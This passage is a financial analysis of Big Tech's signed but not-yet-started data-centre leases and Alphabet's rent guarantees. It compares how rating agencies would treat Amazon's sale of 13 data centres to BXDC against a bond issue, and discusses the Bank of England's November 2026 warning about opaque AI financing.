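| Company | Signed leases that have not started | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $355.7 billion | 30 September 2026 |
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | 30 June 2026 |
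| Oracle | $260 billion | latest filing in early August 2026 |
| Amazon | about $137 billion | latest filing in early August 2026 |
| Alphabet | about $130 billion | 30 September 2026 |

(The figures for Amazon and Alphabet are own arithmetic.)

Meta's total comes from 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), Microsoft's from The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*, and Oracle's from Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026). The Alphabet estimate is Hudson Labs' figure of $85.2 billion for the end of June, increased by the 53.2% growth that Sean reports for the next quarter.

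Amazon's figure is Reuters' August total of $1.09 trillion minus the other four companies' figures. This calculation uses about $279 billion for Meta at the end of June. 金融界 gave $347 billion for that date, but this seems to include $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July.

The amounts in the table add up to about $1.21 trillion, roughly $90 billion less than Sean's total. The difference probably comes from growth in lease commitments at Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon since the dates shown.

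Moody's counted $231 billion of these commitments for the same five companies in 2024 and $662 billion in 2025, and the total has since roughly doubled in less than a year. Microsoft's commitments rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to 9fin. Meta's were $182.9 billion at the end of March, according to The Business Times' *Meta, Microsoft lead US$850 billion boom in data centre leases* (June 2026), and about twice that six months later.

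The $1.3 trillion should not be added to the companies' debt because, as Reuters explains, it is a plain sum of payments over many years, whereas a lease liability is a present value. Amazon's 12 years of rent to BXDC's ventures total $4.9 billion but have a present value of about $3.6 billion. If the same ratio applied to the $1.3 trillion, the companies would record roughly $950 billion when the leases started, and less if the leases were longer (own arithmetic). Even $950 billion would be more than three times the $285 billion of lease liabilities they had recorded by August.

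Some of Microsoft's leases depend on conditions that the parties have yet to meet, according to btw.media, and its lease terms range from one to 20 years. Oracle's commitments look larger for its size, since the $260 billion is nearly seven times the lease liabilities it has recorded.

Amazon's lease commitments are much smaller than Meta's or Microsoft's, probably because it owns more of its data centers. Its most recent detailed schedule, in edgar.tools' *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES*, shows a total of $96.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly two thirds of it due after 2030. The BXDC lease would add about 4% to Amazon's mid-2026 total if Amazon included it, and is less than 0.4% of the five companies' combined total (own arithmetic). Amazon would need many more such sales to depend on landlords as heavily as Meta does.

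### Guarantees of other companies' rent

Some hyperscalers also promise to pay if another tenant fails to. Alphabet had signed $48.0 billion of these guarantees by the end of September, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space, though probably at a time when demand for computing space is low.

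A company generally records a guarantee like this at its estimated fair value when it signs. That can be a small fraction of the maximum payment if default looks unlikely. But a tenant doesn't have to record a residual value guarantee inside a lease until a payment is probable.

Amazon.com's guarantee to BXDC's ventures is simpler because it covers the rent of Amazon's own subsidiary, whose lease liability already appears in the group's accounts. Counting the guarantee as well would count the same rent twice.

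### How rating agencies adjust debt

Moody's adds both operating and finance lease liabilities to a company's debt and includes rent when it calculates interest expense. It adds leases that have not started when they begin, but analysts also consider them in advance. The five companies' $662 billion in such commitments at the end of 2025 equaled 113% of their adjusted debt. Moody's noted that the amount later added to debt would be smaller because it would be discounted.

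Moody's can also depart from its standard method if it believes the reported liability understates what a company will probably pay. It may then add rent for a likely renewal, a likely payment under a residual value guarantee, or both. Moody's did not announce such an adjustment for Meta in its report, but said it would keep assessing the exposure as the start of the leases approached.

S&P's standard method is broadly similar to Moody's. It treats reported lease liabilities as debt and can add guarantees of other parties' borrowing. However, S&P usually subtracts a company's spare cash from the total, whereas Moody's focuses more on the gross amount.

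### Whether the sale improves Amazon's adjusted debt

Amazon can raise $4.4 billion by selling bonds or by selling most of the 13 buildings. This table compares how much each option would add to its debt, after an agency's adjustments, if Amazon spent the money on new equipment.

| Source of the money, and how an agency treats it | Added to adjusted debt |
|---|---|
| A bond | $4.4 billion |
| The sale, counting 12 years of rent | $3.6 billion |
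| The sale, also counting Amazon's share of the ventures' mortgages | $4.2 billion |
| The sale, counting 12 years of rent and one renewal | $5.9 billion |

(All figures are own arithmetic. Rent is discounted at 5%.)

Under the standard treatment, the sale adds $0.8 billion less to Amazon's debt than a bond would. Subtracting spare cash, as S&P does, doesn't change that gap, because the sale and the bond raise the same amount of cash. The gap nearly disappears if an agency counts Amazon's share of the mortgages as debt. An agency has good reason to leave that share out, though, because the loans are non-recourse and Amazon could let the lenders take the buildings.

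If Moody's decided that Amazon was likely to renew, the sale could look worse than a bond. Analysts would also have to consider that Amazon would get ten more years in the buildings for the extra rent. But the example shows how much of the apparent improvement comes from counting rent only until 2038.

The first year's rent is about $350 million, while a 6% bond for $4.4 billion would cost $264 million a year in interest (own arithmetic). If an agency counts all of the rent as interest, then from the first year the ratio of Amazon's earnings to its interest expense is slightly lower after the sale than after the bond issue.

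After six years the lease liability would have fallen to about $2.2 billion, while a long bond would still be $4.4 billion. The liability would be lower because Amazon would have paid more cash, about $2.25 billion in rent compared with $1.6 billion in interest on the bond. A ten-year renewal on the same rent schedule would then put roughly $4.2 billion back on the balance sheet around 2038 (own arithmetic).

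Another disadvantage of leasing, Moody's points out, is that a company can't sell or pledge a data center it does not own. After the sale, the only part of these buildings Amazon can use to support a loan in an emergency will be its minority stake.

A rating agency is therefore unlikely to view Amazon much more favorably because of this sale. The deal's main financial advantage is that someone else bears most of the risk that the buildings will lose value, and a debt ratio measures that poorly.

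### The Bank of England's warning

In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Its Financial Stability Report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was concerned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

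The BXDC deal is less opaque than many private financings. BXDC is a listed company, and the price, cap rate, lease length, rent increases and guarantor are public. An investor can estimate most of the returns from those terms. The important undisclosed terms are the renewal rent, the power rights and the cost of the mortgages, and a shareholder should want all three before relying on a forecast for 2038.

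The deal is also fairly simple. Unlike Meta's guarantee for Hyperion, it doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a residual value payment to work out what the company owes.

"Circular" financing usually means that a supplier invests in a customer, which then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. BXDC's purchase does not work that way, although Amazon will receive about a quarter of what remains of its own rent after the ventures' costs. A more serious but less direct connection is that AWS earns money from AI developers, including Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested. If those customers cut their spending, AWS would need less space and the value of Amazon's investments would probably fall too.

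The warning's point about stress spreading applies best here. Blackstone manages BXDC, and its funds are investing in Oracle's Michigan campus. It also controls QTS, a developer that, according to 9fin, was planning to sell debt for a Microsoft site. Blue Owl backs both Hyperion and the purchase in Virginia, and PIMCO has lent to both Hyperion and the Michigan campus. These firms invest through separate funds, so one fund's loss does not automatically fall on another. But if Oracle had trouble and PIMCO's clients wanted their money back, lenders might charge more for every data center loan, including those BXDC's ventures will have to refinance.

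Amazon's rent payments would protect BXDC from much of that until the mortgages came due. But they wouldn't protect its share price, and BXDC needs to sell shares to grow. A fall in the market for AI companies could therefore stop BXDC's next purchase even while Amazon was paying full rent on these data centers.
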